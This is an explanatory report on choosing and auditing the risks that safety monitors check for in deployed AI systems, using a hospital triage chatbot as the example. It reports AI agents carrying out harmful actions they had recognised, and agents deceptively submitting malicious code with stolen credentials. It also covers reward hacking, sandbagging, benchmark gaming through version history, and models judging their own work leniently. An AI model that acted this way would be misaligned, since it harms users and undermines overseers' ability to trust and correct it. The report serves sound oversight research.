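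General-purpose models from developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team carried out the harmful action in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. When the user's instruction stated the danger in one sentence, they did so in 1.1% to 22% of runs. For Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the rate was at most 3.6% in any of five configurations. In three of those configurations, the agents completed no more than about two thirds of the harmless versions of the tasks, so they avoided harm partly by doing less.

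The agents that caused harm had nearly always opened the pages that contained the decisive facts. In more than 80% of its harmful runs, one DeepSeek model stated the conflict in its reasoning and then confirmed the booking anyway.

*SayDo* (Alt, 2026) found a similar pattern in robot control. In one task, someone asks a robot to put everything that needs to stay cold in a laboratory reagent fridge, and one of the items is a *Salmonella* culture. Six models chose unsafe actions in 14% of cases when describing in a chat what a robot should do, and in 47% when controlling a simulated arm. Only the three open-weight models chose unsafe actions more often when controlling the arm.

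In 73% of all unsafe episodes, the model had flagged the hazard before acting. But in 32% of the unsafe episodes where models controlled the robot step by step, they never mentioned the hazard. *AURA-Eval* (2026) found that in tasks with no safe way to proceed, about 20% of frontier models' outputs showed no awareness of the risk.

Correlated blind spots matter most in these silent cases, where the model doesn't recognize the hazard. Another instance of the same model is likely to miss it too, so having that instance set the scope offers little protection. When a model flags a hazard but goes ahead anyway, another instance could have put that hazard in the scope, and a detector would then check for it regardless of what the acting instance decided.

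### Leniency towards its own work

A single agent has a further weakness, because models tend to rate an action as safer when it appears as their own earlier turn in the conversation than when they see it in a fresh one. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that, in one test with insecure code, models were five times as likely to approve a change when it appeared as their own turn. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the code made little difference, and letting a model reason more didn't consistently reduce the bias.

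The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself, and often disappeared when the action came from another model. A developer who tests a self-checking agent on ready-made examples may therefore miss the problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found a related weakness. Models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from outside.

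Neither study tested the scoping step. But if the triage chatbot revised its own checks after a long session in which it had told many patients to wait, those earlier answers could make under-triage seem less worth monitoring. The hospital can easily avoid this by running the scoping step in a fresh session. An agent could also narrow its own checks on purpose, but all the failures described here can happen without that intent.

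A fresh session doesn't remove a model's preference for its own kind of answer. In Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues' *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models answered 620 questions from practising US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to each question without knowing which model had written them. The measure of bias for an answer was

bias = average rank from the seven other judges − rank from the model that wrote it

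Rank 1 is best, so a positive number means that a model placed its own answer higher than the other judges did. This bias averaged 1.22 places, and all eight models showed it, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Removing the scoring criteria left the average almost unchanged at 1.26. Showing the authors' names reduced the bias slightly, so the models were probably responding more to style or content than to the names.

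*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that many earlier measures confused bias with quality, since a strong model is right to prefer its own answers to a weak model's. Ansari and colleagues avoid that problem by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. But their measure can't show which judge is right, and doctors have not finished reviewing the answers.

The preferences that shape a model's answers probably also influence which answers it rates as bad. A scoping agent that shares the chatbot's model may therefore be less likely to list the chatbot's habits as risks. A sibling model from the same company might have the same weakness. Judges ranked answers from their own company's two models 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, but this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so the effect on the sibling alone is unclear.

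Even using a different company's model may not help with preferences that most models share. In the same study, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better. If long answers cause patients to miss the instruction to call an ambulance, scoping agents from several companies might all overlook the problem.

### A hazard tool that analysed itself

Tetteh and colleagues tested whether their hazard-analysis tool could work out its own rules from a description of itself. A keyword scanner searched the resulting analysis for signs of the tool's 21 analysis principles and 8 governance principles.

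| Models | Analysis principles recovered (of 21) | Governance principles recovered (of 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 18 | 8 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | 12 | 3 |

Tetteh and colleagues conclude that the models' ability limits what a self-analysis finds. But the amount of text also matters, because a longer analysis is more likely to contain the right keywords. In separate runs, Claude Sonnet 4 listed 248 unsafe actions and GPT-4o listed 48. When the researchers expanded the tool's description from 227 to 490 words without adding any components, the weaker pair's governance score rose from 3 to 8, matching the stronger pair's.

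The prompt contained all 29 principles, so a model could score well by repeating them. Copying can't explain everything, since the weaker pair recovered six of the eight governance principles in one run when the prompt contained none of them. Still, the researchers already knew about every principle on the list. At least one came from a fault they had seen in practice, when the tool reported total disagreement between two models that had only used different names for the same things.

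The experiment therefore provides weaker evidence than the discovery of an unknown hazard would. It was scored against an answer key, so missing a principle that nobody had thought of would not lower the score. The tool makes the model consider every type of unsafe action for each control it lists, but a control missing from that list gets no entry. A stronger test would have outside safety engineers examine the tool independently and compare their findings with its self-analysis. Tetteh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such comparison.

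They also repeated the test on a second tool, an AI assistant for reviewing code, and the stronger pair again recovered all eight governance principles. The same scanner found almost none of them in analyses of a car's automatic braking system. This suggests that the principles suit AI-assisted tools in general, but it doesn't show that the list is complete.

An earlier result also failed to replicate. In an exploratory run, the governance score rose steadily as the researchers strengthened the principles in the prompt, and it reached its maximum only with the full set. When they repeated the experiment with a fixed seed and temperature zero, the five versions of the prompt, from no principles to the full set, scored 6, 2, 3, 2 and 3. Further repeats suggested that much of this variation was noise. A team that gets one impressive self-analysis from its scoping agent should therefore repeat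 the analysis before relying on it.

### When people can't read everything

Despite these weaknesses, people often need AI systems to review other AI systems. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents in a hacking test attacked the model repository Hugging Face. The evidence for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The three investigators had six days on site and had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. GPT-5.6 Sol also ran about 5% of the agents under investigation, and another OpenAI model ran nearly all the others.

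METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calls its AI helpers "often-unreliable". One missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that didn't exist. The helpers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the reviewer didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer then suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

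This resembles a shared blind spot, but a model from another company might have made the same mistake. The investigators thought a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also said a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured how well AI auditors do on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a threshold where 5% of harmless transcripts raised a false alarm, the best auditors caught nearly all cases of reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to improve its score. They caught about 80% of sandbagging cases, in which an agent hides what it can do.

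Suppose 100 of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging. An auditor with those error rates would flag about 80 of them and 495 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Hall and Thompson consider such auditors very useful for estimating how common a problem is, but not for catching nearly every case. They have not yet tested whether auditors are more lenient towards models from their own company.

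These auditors also knew what kinds of misbehaviour to look for, because people had chosen the categories. The amount of text is a good reason to let AI read transcripts and live traffic, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the categories without review, since a person can check the scope in an afternoon.

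## Which ways of setting the scope leave out less?

A hospital that wants fewer gaps in its triage chatbot's monitoring can change how it chooses the scope before launch. It can require the scoping agent to give an answer for every category, replace the agent's judgment with written rules, fix some categories in advance, combine several lists, or have a person review the result. The evidence for these methods comes from different tasks, so the methods can't be ranked on one scale.

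In the earlier examples, the agent leaves out failure to respond properly to suicidal patients, which the taxonomy includes. The taxonomy has no category for giving less urgent advice when a relative plays down the symptoms.

### Making the model answer for every category

In forced enumeration, an ordinary program creates a slot for each category in the taxonomy. The model must either describe how the risk could arise in this deployment or explain why it doesn't apply, and the program can send back any empty slot. The suicide category then gets an answer even though nothing in the description suggests that risk.

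Tetteh and colleagues built their hazard-analysis tool this way, except that its slots come from the system's actions and not from a list of risks. The tool follows STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that engineers use in aviation, rail and other hazardous industries. As Mylius (2025) explains in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, the analyst takes every action that some part of the system can perform and asks whether harm could follow if:

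- the action doesn't happen;
- the action happens but is wrong or unnecessary;
- the action comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order;
- the action lasts too long or stops too soon.

One of the chatbot's actions is telling a patient to seek emergency care. Asking what happens if it fails to do this leads to under-triage, and asking what happens if it does this unnecessarily leads to needless ambulance calls. Asking what happens if it stops too soon could turn up the risk that the taxonomy lacks, which is that the chatbot drops its warning after a relative's reassurance. But a model that doesn't think of relatives will answer that last question with a different example.

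Mylius argues that STPA finds causes of harm that an unstructured analysis may miss. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects that the company could probably have used to prevent at least four major incidents, had it known about them earlier. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much an unstructured review of the same system would have found. The four main findings of Tetteh and colleagues don't include a comparison of slots with free lists either.

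The *LITMUS* test indirectly supports forced enumeration. When a plain model was asked about named risks one at a time, it missed almost none of the relevant ones, but it also accepted about a quarter of the irrelevant ones. At that rate, forced enumeration would add about four unnecessary detectors in the earlier example, where 16 of 24 categories are irrelevant.

A model can fill every slot and still produce a thin analysis. Tetteh and colleagues ran their tool with five models on an emergency braking system, an infusion pump and an automatic landing system for drones. Claude Sonnet 4 listed an average of 183 unsafe actions per system, and GPT-4o listed 45. The program made each model's slots from the components and actions that model had proposed, so a model that proposed fewer had fewer slots to fill. A fixed taxonomy gives every model the same slots, but it leaves out any risk that doesn't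 fit one of its categories.

The model can also fill a slot with a bad reason. It might write that suicidal thoughts are "not applicable" because the chatbot only assesses symptoms. The detector would stay off, as it would with a free list, but a nurse could now read the reason and reject it. Reviewers should read the exclusions at least as carefully as the selected risks.

### Rules that infer the risks

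The hospital could instead take the judgment about relevance away from the model. Goyal, Kamath and Sunder (2026), in *Automating AI Risk Profiling with LLM-Engineered OWL Axioms and Reasoning*, describe how Siemens assesses its AI projects. Staff answer 33 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the system processes personal data, and 63 rules connect combinations of answers to hazards. Two of the rules are:

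AI model AND (text OR audio OR image OR video output) → hallucination

personal data AND full automation → legal limits on automated decisions

Experts apply the rules by hand, which is slow and gives inconsistent results. Goyal and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate the rules into a formal logical language. A reasoner, a program that derives what follows logically from a set of statements, then worked out which hazards applied to each project.

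They encoded 50 rules and tested them on two projects. The reasoner identified 42 hazards for an invented HR chatbot, designed to trigger as many rules as possible, and 11 for a real voice assistant. It took less than a second per project, and on 15 representative rules its results matched the experts' assessment exactly. Since Siemens experts normally work from the same rules, the match mainly shows that the reasoner applied the rules correctly. It can't show whether the rules cover every hazard worth watching.

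Rules remove the instability of language models. The same answers always give the same scope, and a reviewer can trace each hazard in it to the rule that added it. A rule requiring a suicide detector for any chatbot to which patients describe their health would work every time, provided someone had written it.

Every rule the model translated needed at least one correction, and Goyal and colleagues sorted the model's mistakes into five types. Four of these can't be seen by reading the text, but some were easy to catch once the reasoner ran. For example, one version of the hallucination rule classified the HR chatbot itself as a kind of hazard.

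Another type of mistake is more dangerous for monitoring. When the model wrote up a project's details, it labelled the output with the general term "modality" where the rules required "text" or "audio", so the rules didn't fire. The reasoner had made no logical mistake, so it gave no error message, and the result looked the same as for a project without the hazard. The system was designed to prevent silent omissions like this one. To catch such mistakes, the hospital would need at least one test case for each rule where it already knows the rule should fire.

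Wrong answers to the questionnaire cause the same problem. The voice assistant's profile states that it processes no personal data, so the rules about personal data did not trigger. If users tell the assistant their names and addresses, that answer is wrong. Daly and colleagues measured 81% accuracy for a small, older model on a similar questionnaire. At that rate, about six of the 33 answers would be wrong, and a single wrong answer can prevent several rules from triggering.

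### Categories that nobody may drop

One of the Siemens rules flags distribution shift for every project. Distribution shift is the danger that real inputs will differ from the data a model learned from. A set of such unconditional rules forms a fixed minimum that no description, questionnaire answer or model can remove.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses this approach for the most advanced models. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. A company that signs must always assess four "specified systemic risks". They are listed in an appendix to the code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces online:

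- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model;
- help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

The company must also search for other risks. It starts from five broad types, such as risks to public health and to fundamental rights, and considers incidents, near misses and what it has learned from monitoring. This search can add risks, but it can't remove any of the four. The code also requires the company to define measurable levels of model capability for each of the four. For other risks, the company may use different criteria if such levels aren't suitable.

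The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce those duties on 2 August 2026 and sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). The code was still in use that October, when the European Commission's digital department published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how companies should divide responsibility for risk under the code.

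None of this covers the hospital, because the safety chapter applies to models and not to the systems others build with them. Its drafters expected only 5 to 15 companies to fall under these duties. Its four risks would also have little relevance to a triage chatbot. The hospital would have to write its own minimum, perhaps starting with under-triage, unsafe medication advice, missed crisis messages and leaks of patient data. If the minimum includes four of eight relevant categories, scope recall can't fall below 50%, however badly the scoping agent does. This minimum could also serve as the trusted baseline for the add-but-never-remove rule.

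A mandatory category can still get poor coverage. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that the existing requirements leave companies "considerable discretion" over how they evaluate biological risks. Companies use different methods and baselines, so their results are hard to compare. A hospital could likewise meet its own requirement to monitor for suicide risk with a detector that looks only for the word "suicide" and misses a patient who writes about taking all their pills.

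Fixed lists also go out of date. The code's drafters recommended regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency changes only in exceptional cases. A hospital can revise its minimum much more often, but each addition brings false alarms, and dropping a mandatory category is harder than adding one. A minimum therefore works best when it is short and contains only risks the hospital would want to monitor regardless of the description.

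### Combining several lists

All of these methods could still depend on one model's answers from one run. Merging lists can help. ThreMoLIA covered more known flaws when its two documented lists were merged. In the due-diligence study, searching in new directions added more criteria than searching further in the old ones.

The gain depends on how the hospital merges the lists. Suppose three independent runs each have a 60% chance of including a given relevant risk and a 10% chance of including a given irrelevant one.

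| The scope keeps a risk that appears in | Chance of keeping the relevant risk | Chance of keeping the irrelevant risk |
|---|---|---|
| at least one list | 93.6% | 27.1% |
| at least two lists | 64.8% | 2.8% |
| all three lists | 21.6% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three runs to agree keeps the relevant risk far less often than a single run would, even though it makes the scope look reliable. A majority vote removes most of the irrelevant risks but is barely better than a single run at keeping the relevant one. A hospital that worries mainly about omissions should keep every risk that any run proposes and remove the irrelevant ones afterwards. The tool built by Tetteh and colleagues similarly shows the engineer where models disagree instead of averaging out the disagreement.

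Extra models don't always add anything. When that tool analysed itself with each of four models, GPT-4o found 9 of the 21 analysis principles, GPT-4o-mini 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash 15 and Claude Sonnet 4 17. Combined, they also found 17, so the other three added nothing to Claude Sonnet 4's list. Merging results also can't recover the suicide category if the shared description leads every run to omit it.

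### Estimating what is still missing

The overlap between two lists of risks gives a rough estimate of how many risks are on neither list. Biologists use the same idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and see what share of a second catch carries the mark.

Suppose one run lists 14 relevant risks, another lists 12, and 10 appear on both. The second run found 10 of the first run's 14 risks, or 71%. If it was equally good at finding all the other relevant risks, its 12 must be about 71% of the total, which gives 12 / 0.714, or about 17. In general,

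estimated total = *n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub> / *m*

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of risks they share. The two lists contain 14 + 12 − 10 = 16 different risks, so the estimate suggests that only about one is missing.

The calculation assumes that a risk on the first list was no more likely than any other to appear on the second. This is rarely true of language models, because both runs tend to list the obvious risks and miss the obscure ones. Suppose there are also eight relevant risks that neither run would ever list. The lists and their overlap stay the same, so the estimate is still 17, but the true total is now about 25. The hospital would think it had found about 95% of the risks when it had found 64%.

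The error grows with the correlation between the lists. The next table assumes 20 relevant risks and two runs that each find 60% of them. It gives average results for different values of *ρ*, the correlation between one run finding a risk and the other finding it.

| Correlation (*ρ*) | Risks on both lists | Different risks found | Estimated total | Estimated missing | Actually missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
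| 0 | 7.2 | 16.8 | 20 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 9.6 | 14.4 | 15 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 |

As the lists become more alike, the number of missing risks rises while the estimate of that number falls to zero. Two identical lists seem to prove that the search is complete, but both runs may have missed the same risks.

The self-analysis by Tetteh and colleagues shows this with real models, because the full set of 21 principles was known. In one test, Claude Opus 4.8 found 17 and Claude Sonnet 4 found 16, for a combined 18. They must have shared 15, so the estimated total is 17 × 16 / 15, or about 18. By that estimate, the two models together missed nothing, but they actually missed three principles. For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini in the four-model comparison, the formula gives exactly 17, although four were missing. A keyword scanner counted the principles, so the individual figures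 are rough.

The estimate can also be too high. If two runs describe the same risk in different words and a program fails to match them, the overlap looks too small. If the program matches only 6 of the 10 shared risks in the first example, the estimate rises from 17 to 28. Tetteh and colleagues found agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower with their word-matching method than with a method that compares meanings. A fixed taxonomy avoids most of this problem. Two searches designed to look in different places will also overlap less, which raises the estimate even if together they find everything.

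A high estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, once someone has checked the matching, but a low one is only weak evidence that the search is complete. To make that evidence stronger, the hospital needs lists that miss different things. A second run of the same model is a poor choice, and even another company's model may make many of the same mistakes, as Kim and colleagues found. A description written by patients or a list written by a nurse would probably help more.

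### How a draft affects its reviewer

An experienced triage nurse has probably seen relatives talk patients out of worrying, so the nurse may be able to name a risk missing from the taxonomy. Whether the nurse does could depend on what the hospital asks the nurse to do.

Most tools show the reviewer a draft list of risks to approve. The reviewer only has to judge the risks on the page, but has to remember any missing ones without a prompt while reading about other things. Reaching the end of the list also feels like finishing the task.

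*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses two biases that make this worse. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Anchoring makes people more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. In a scope review, automation bias can lead people to keep an irrelevant risk because the tool suggested it (an error of commission) or to leave out a relevant risk because the tool didn't list it (an error of omission).

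Experiments on related tasks suggest that the effect can be large. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. The RubricBench annotators also judged answers much less accurately with a model's criteria than with human ones. Neither experiment involved choosing risks to monitor, and someone reviewing a scope can add missing risks, whereas those annotators couldn't add criteria.

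Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people record their own view before they see the AI system's. To set a scope this way, the nurse would list the risks first and then compare that list with the agent's draft. In an invented example, 20 risks are relevant and the agent's draft contains 15. Working alone, the nurse would think of 12, including three of the five that the draft lacks, so the combined list would have 18. If the same nurse read the same draft first and then thought of only one of the missing five, the final list would have 16.

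If the nurse writes a list before seeing the agent's, the two lists can also be used to estimate the total number of risks by capture-recapture. The nurse's 12 risks and the agent's 15 have nine in common, which gives an estimated total of 15 × 12 / 9 = 20. This estimate isn't possible if the nurse only approves the agent's draft, because nobody knows what the nurse would have written without it. The nurse and the agent probably still share some blind spots when they write separately.

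*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) shows how independent human work can reveal something that a check of AI output might miss. The paper estimates how much AI helps attackers in nine scenarios. For one scenario, nine security experts made their own estimates, which were compared with those of language models playing the part of experts. The models often predicted much smaller increases in the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage, and their estimates were more certain.

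A single expert also reviewed all the models' estimates for implausible values. Such a review can catch an absurd figure but could easily miss a set of believable figures that are all somewhat low. Comparison with the human estimates revealed this pattern, although it doesn't prove that the models were wrong. A reviewer could similarly approve a draft scope in which every entry is reasonable but the list is too short.

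### For and against human sign-off

Mitchell and colleagues consider human oversight critical because testers can't list in advance every way a flexible AI system might fail. A reviewer at the hospital may also know things that no document contains, such as how patients behave at three in the morning. A named person who signs the scope can be asked to explain it later, so they have a reason to read it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls human oversight the safeguard that every legal regime it covers relies on.

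They object that overseeing AI tends to make people worse at overseeing it. Someone who approves AI output all day pays less attention to each item, an effect known as approval fatigue. Someone who no longer does the underlying work gradually loses the skill needed to judge it. If the hospital's staff only ever approve drafts, in a few years there may be nobody left who could write a good scope without a draft. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a feedback loop in which a system trained on approvals learns to produce whatever tired reviewers accept. A scoping agent trained this way could well learn to produce a short, tidy list with confident reasons.

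Much of the research behind this argument concerns people supervising AI agents that repeatedly ask for permission. A scope is one document that someone reviews before launch, so approval fatigue should matter less. To the objection that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines, Mitchell and colleagues reply that an agent's actions are much harder to follow than a page of search results. Their reply applies less to a draft scope, which is more like the page of results. Anchoring can still affect a single review, and fatigue becomes a problem again if a hospital has hundreds of AI applications or an agent that revises its scope every week.

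Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) said they checked AI output more carefully when the stakes seemed high and accepted low-stakes results more readily. Under time pressure, they put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI system produced its answer. Some kept approving actions without thinking about the content. These findings matter for scope reviews, which often come just before launch and may look like low-stakes paperwork even when patients' safety depends on them.

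The hospital can test whether its reviewers notice omissions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI system's output to see whether people catch them. To apply this to a scope, someone could delete a category that the hospital knows is relevant and see whether the reviewer puts it back. A program should restore the category before launch whether or not the reviewer notices. A reviewer who restores four out of ten deleted categories probably catches fewer than 40% of real omissions, because the hospital can only delete risks it already knows about, and these tend to be easier to notice.

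The hospital could also track how long reviews take and how often reviewers change the draft. If nobody has added a risk in the last fifty reviews, the agent may be excellent, or the reviewers may have stopped thinking about what is missing. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that people may start working to improve the numbers. A reviewer who knows the hospital counts added risks can easily add a few pointless ones.

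Having a person write a full list before every launch would take a lot of work, much of it on applications that can do little harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends closer human involvement where the stakes are high or the people affected are vulnerable. On that basis, a nurse should write a list for the triage chatbot before seeing the agent's draft. For an internal spell-checker, it may be enough for someone to read the agent's reasons for excluding each category.

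## How can a missing risk be found once the system is running?

Once the triage chatbot is running, its conversations contain evidence that nobody had before launch. Detectors for the risks in the scope don't check most of it. To find a missing risk, the hospital has to examine some conversations for any problem, whether or not it falls within the scope.

Rao and colleagues list finding unexpected consequences as one of three purposes of monitoring after deployment, but participants in their NIST workshops described few settled ways to do it. They complained of missing standards and no clear plan for responding to anomalies. They also mentioned the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where data is easy to get. Alerts are the easiest data to get from a monitoring system.

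### Sampling with every detector switched on

The simplest check is to take a random sample of traffic and run every available detector on it, whatever the scope says. Suppose the chatbot serves a large health service and handles one million interactions a month. A risk outside the scope causes harm in 1 of every 10,000 interactions, or 100 a month. The service samples 2% of traffic, and the detector for this risk catches 80% of cases. The expected number of hits is

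1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6

Suppose there are 100 harmful interactions a month, 2% of all interactions are randomly sampled, and the detector flags 80% of the harmful ones in the sample. Each harmful interaction then has a 1.6% chance of being flagged (0.02 × 0.8), so the chance of flagging at least one in a month is 1 − 0.984¹⁰⁰, or about 80%.

If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless interactions, it also raises about 20 false alarms among the 20,000 in the sample. Staff can easily read 22 alerts to find one or two real ones. But if 17 of a taxonomy's 24 categories are outside the scope, the detectors for those categories together raise about 340 false alarms a month. At the 1% false-alarm rate in the earlier examples, they would raise about 3,400.

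The chance of a hit falls quickly for rarer risks.

| Frequency of the missing risk | Harmful interactions per month | Expected hits per month | Chance of a hit within a month | Chance of a hit within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 16 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1.6 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.16 | 15% | 86% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.016 | 1.6% | 18% |

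To have a 95% chance of finding the 1-in-100,000 risk within a month, the service would have to sample about 32% of traffic, which would produce sixteen times as many false alarms as a 2% sample. Smaller services also need to sample a larger share of their traffic. At 10,000 interactions a day, a 2% sample has only a 38% chance of finding the 1-in-10,000 risk in a month.

A month without hits is therefore weak evidence that nothing is missing. In the million-interaction example, it would show with 95% confidence only that the risk occurs less often than about once in 5,300 interactions, or 187 times a month.

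If a risk has no detector, sampling won't catch it, even if the service samples every conversation. The service has no detector for the risk that the chatbot gives less urgent advice when a relative plays down the symptoms. A nurse could read random conversations instead, but reading 200 would give only a 2% chance of seeing a problem that occurs once in 10,000, so the nurse needs some way to find the conversations worth reading.

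### What an "other" category can show

The hospital could have a language model check conversations for the named risks and also report anything harmful that fits none of them. Open-ended questions like this can matter. In the study by Asgari and colleagues, the checklists caught far fewer unplanned omissions after models had deleted the open-ended questions from them.

Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Nudges*, measured how often an "other" category gets used. They built a browser extension that has a language model check each chatbot answer for 14 kinds of problem, such as overconfidence and flattery, with "other" as a fifteenth option. Three people applied the list to the same 100 real conversations. They marked 111 problems and labelled four of them, or 3.6%, as "other". In a two-week field study with 45 users, the model labelled 1.4% of the problems it found as "other".

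The first figure shows that when people noticed a problem, they could nearly always find a name for it on the list. If the figure had been 30%, the list would clearly have been inadequate. Elangovan and colleagues take the low figure as a sign of broad coverage, but it can't show that few risks are missing, because a problem that nobody notices isn't counted under any heading.

Broad categories can also hide new problems. The researchers told the model to use "other" only when no named category fitted cleanly. One named category covers treating the chatbot as a source of medical or legal judgment that someone might act on. That describes almost every conversation with a triage chatbot, so the model could file a new kind of dangerous advice there and leave "other" empty.

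The 3.6% is also imprecise because it is based on only four cases out of 111. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%, and the four cases may come from only two or three conversations. On a separate set of 100 conversations, an independent annotator chose exactly the same categories as the researchers only 45% of the time.

Reading the entries under "other" is more useful than counting them. In the field study, the model flagged 2,908 answers, so the 1.4% of its findings under "other" comes to about 40 problems, which one person could read in a morning. If ten of them described the same problem, it would be a good candidate to add to the scope.

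Staff should not treat an empty category as an all-clear. When the extension showed "No issues detected", some users thought this confirmed that the answer was accurate or safe. One wrote that it "makes me trust the information more".

### Grouping conversations without fixed categories

A model can also describe each problem in its own words. In a test of such free-text labels in *LumiMAS* (2025), a monitoring framework for systems of several AI agents, human reviewers found the labels relevant but inconsistent. The model called some cases of bias "Inconsistent Context Interpretation" and similar ones "Contextual Ambiguity Anomaly". Counting labels by name would make one large problem look like several small ones, so the labels need to be grouped by meaning.

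*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system Anthropic built to group whole conversations this way. A language model first summarises one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done. The system turns the summaries into embeddings, groups similar ones, and has a model write a title for each group. Staff then explore the groups on a map. In 2024, a run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

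Anthropic used Clio to look for unexpected problems after it released a model that could operate a computer, and again before the 2024 US elections. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts that generated search-engine spam. No single conversation broke the rules, so a detector that judged conversations one at a time would have missed the network.

Tamkin and colleagues also had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's existing classifiers. Groups of conversations with high ratings but few flags pointed to gaps in the classifiers, which often missed translations of sexually explicit text, for example. Anthropic already prohibited this content, so the risk was on its list, but the same comparison could expose a group of worrying conversations that no detector covers.

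Clio can't find rare events, because it needs many similar conversations to form a group, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio can't prove that a behaviour is absent. The result also depends on which aspect of a conversation the model summarises. If it summarises the patient's request, a conversation in which a relative plays down chest pain will probably be grouped with other conversations about chest pain. To separate it from them, someone would have to ask the model to summarise something else, such as what made the chatbot change its advice.

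OpenAI has used people's reactions to look for missing risks. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, worked out what ChatGPT might have done wrong, and grouped the results. In one case, a user asked for code to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, but the code deleted entire rows, a mistake that became apparent only when the user complained.

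Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's rules for model behaviour. This helps, but if 1% of other conversations contained a violation, only about 2% of those with a worsening mood would. Sheahan also found that newer models were better at this work, but the test set had a higher share of problem cases than real traffic. The method is least useful when bad advice pleases people. A patient who is relieved to hear that the pain can wait until morning shows no distress, and early users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

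*Hodoscope*, by Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), looks for behaviour that is more common in one group of records than in others. The tool breaks the work of AI agents into single actions, has a model summarise each one without project-specific details, and places similar summaries close together on a map. For group *g* at point *p* on the map, it calculates

difference = *f*<sub>*g*</sub>(*p*) − average of *f*(*p*) over the other groups

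where *f* is the density of a group's actions around that point. A person then inspects the areas where the difference is large and decides whether the behaviour is a problem.

Zhong and colleagues used this to find a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that has been removed from a project. The original code was still in the project's version history, and some agents copied it. After the maintainers fixed the flaw, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%. In a similar case on another test, Claude Opus 4.6, acting as a judge, called looking through the history "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the exploit.

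In three tests, a reviewer following the tool's suggested order reached the first confirmed problem within about four actions on average. Reviewing in random order took 6 to 91 actions, or 6 to 23 times as many. These problems were fairly common, though. In one test, the misbehaviour made up 1.1% of actions, over a hundred times the rate in the sampling example.

The tool works best with a suitable comparison group. The hospital could compare conversations before and after a model update, or at night and during the day. If the chatbot gives in to relatives equally often in both groups, the comparison won't reveal the problem.

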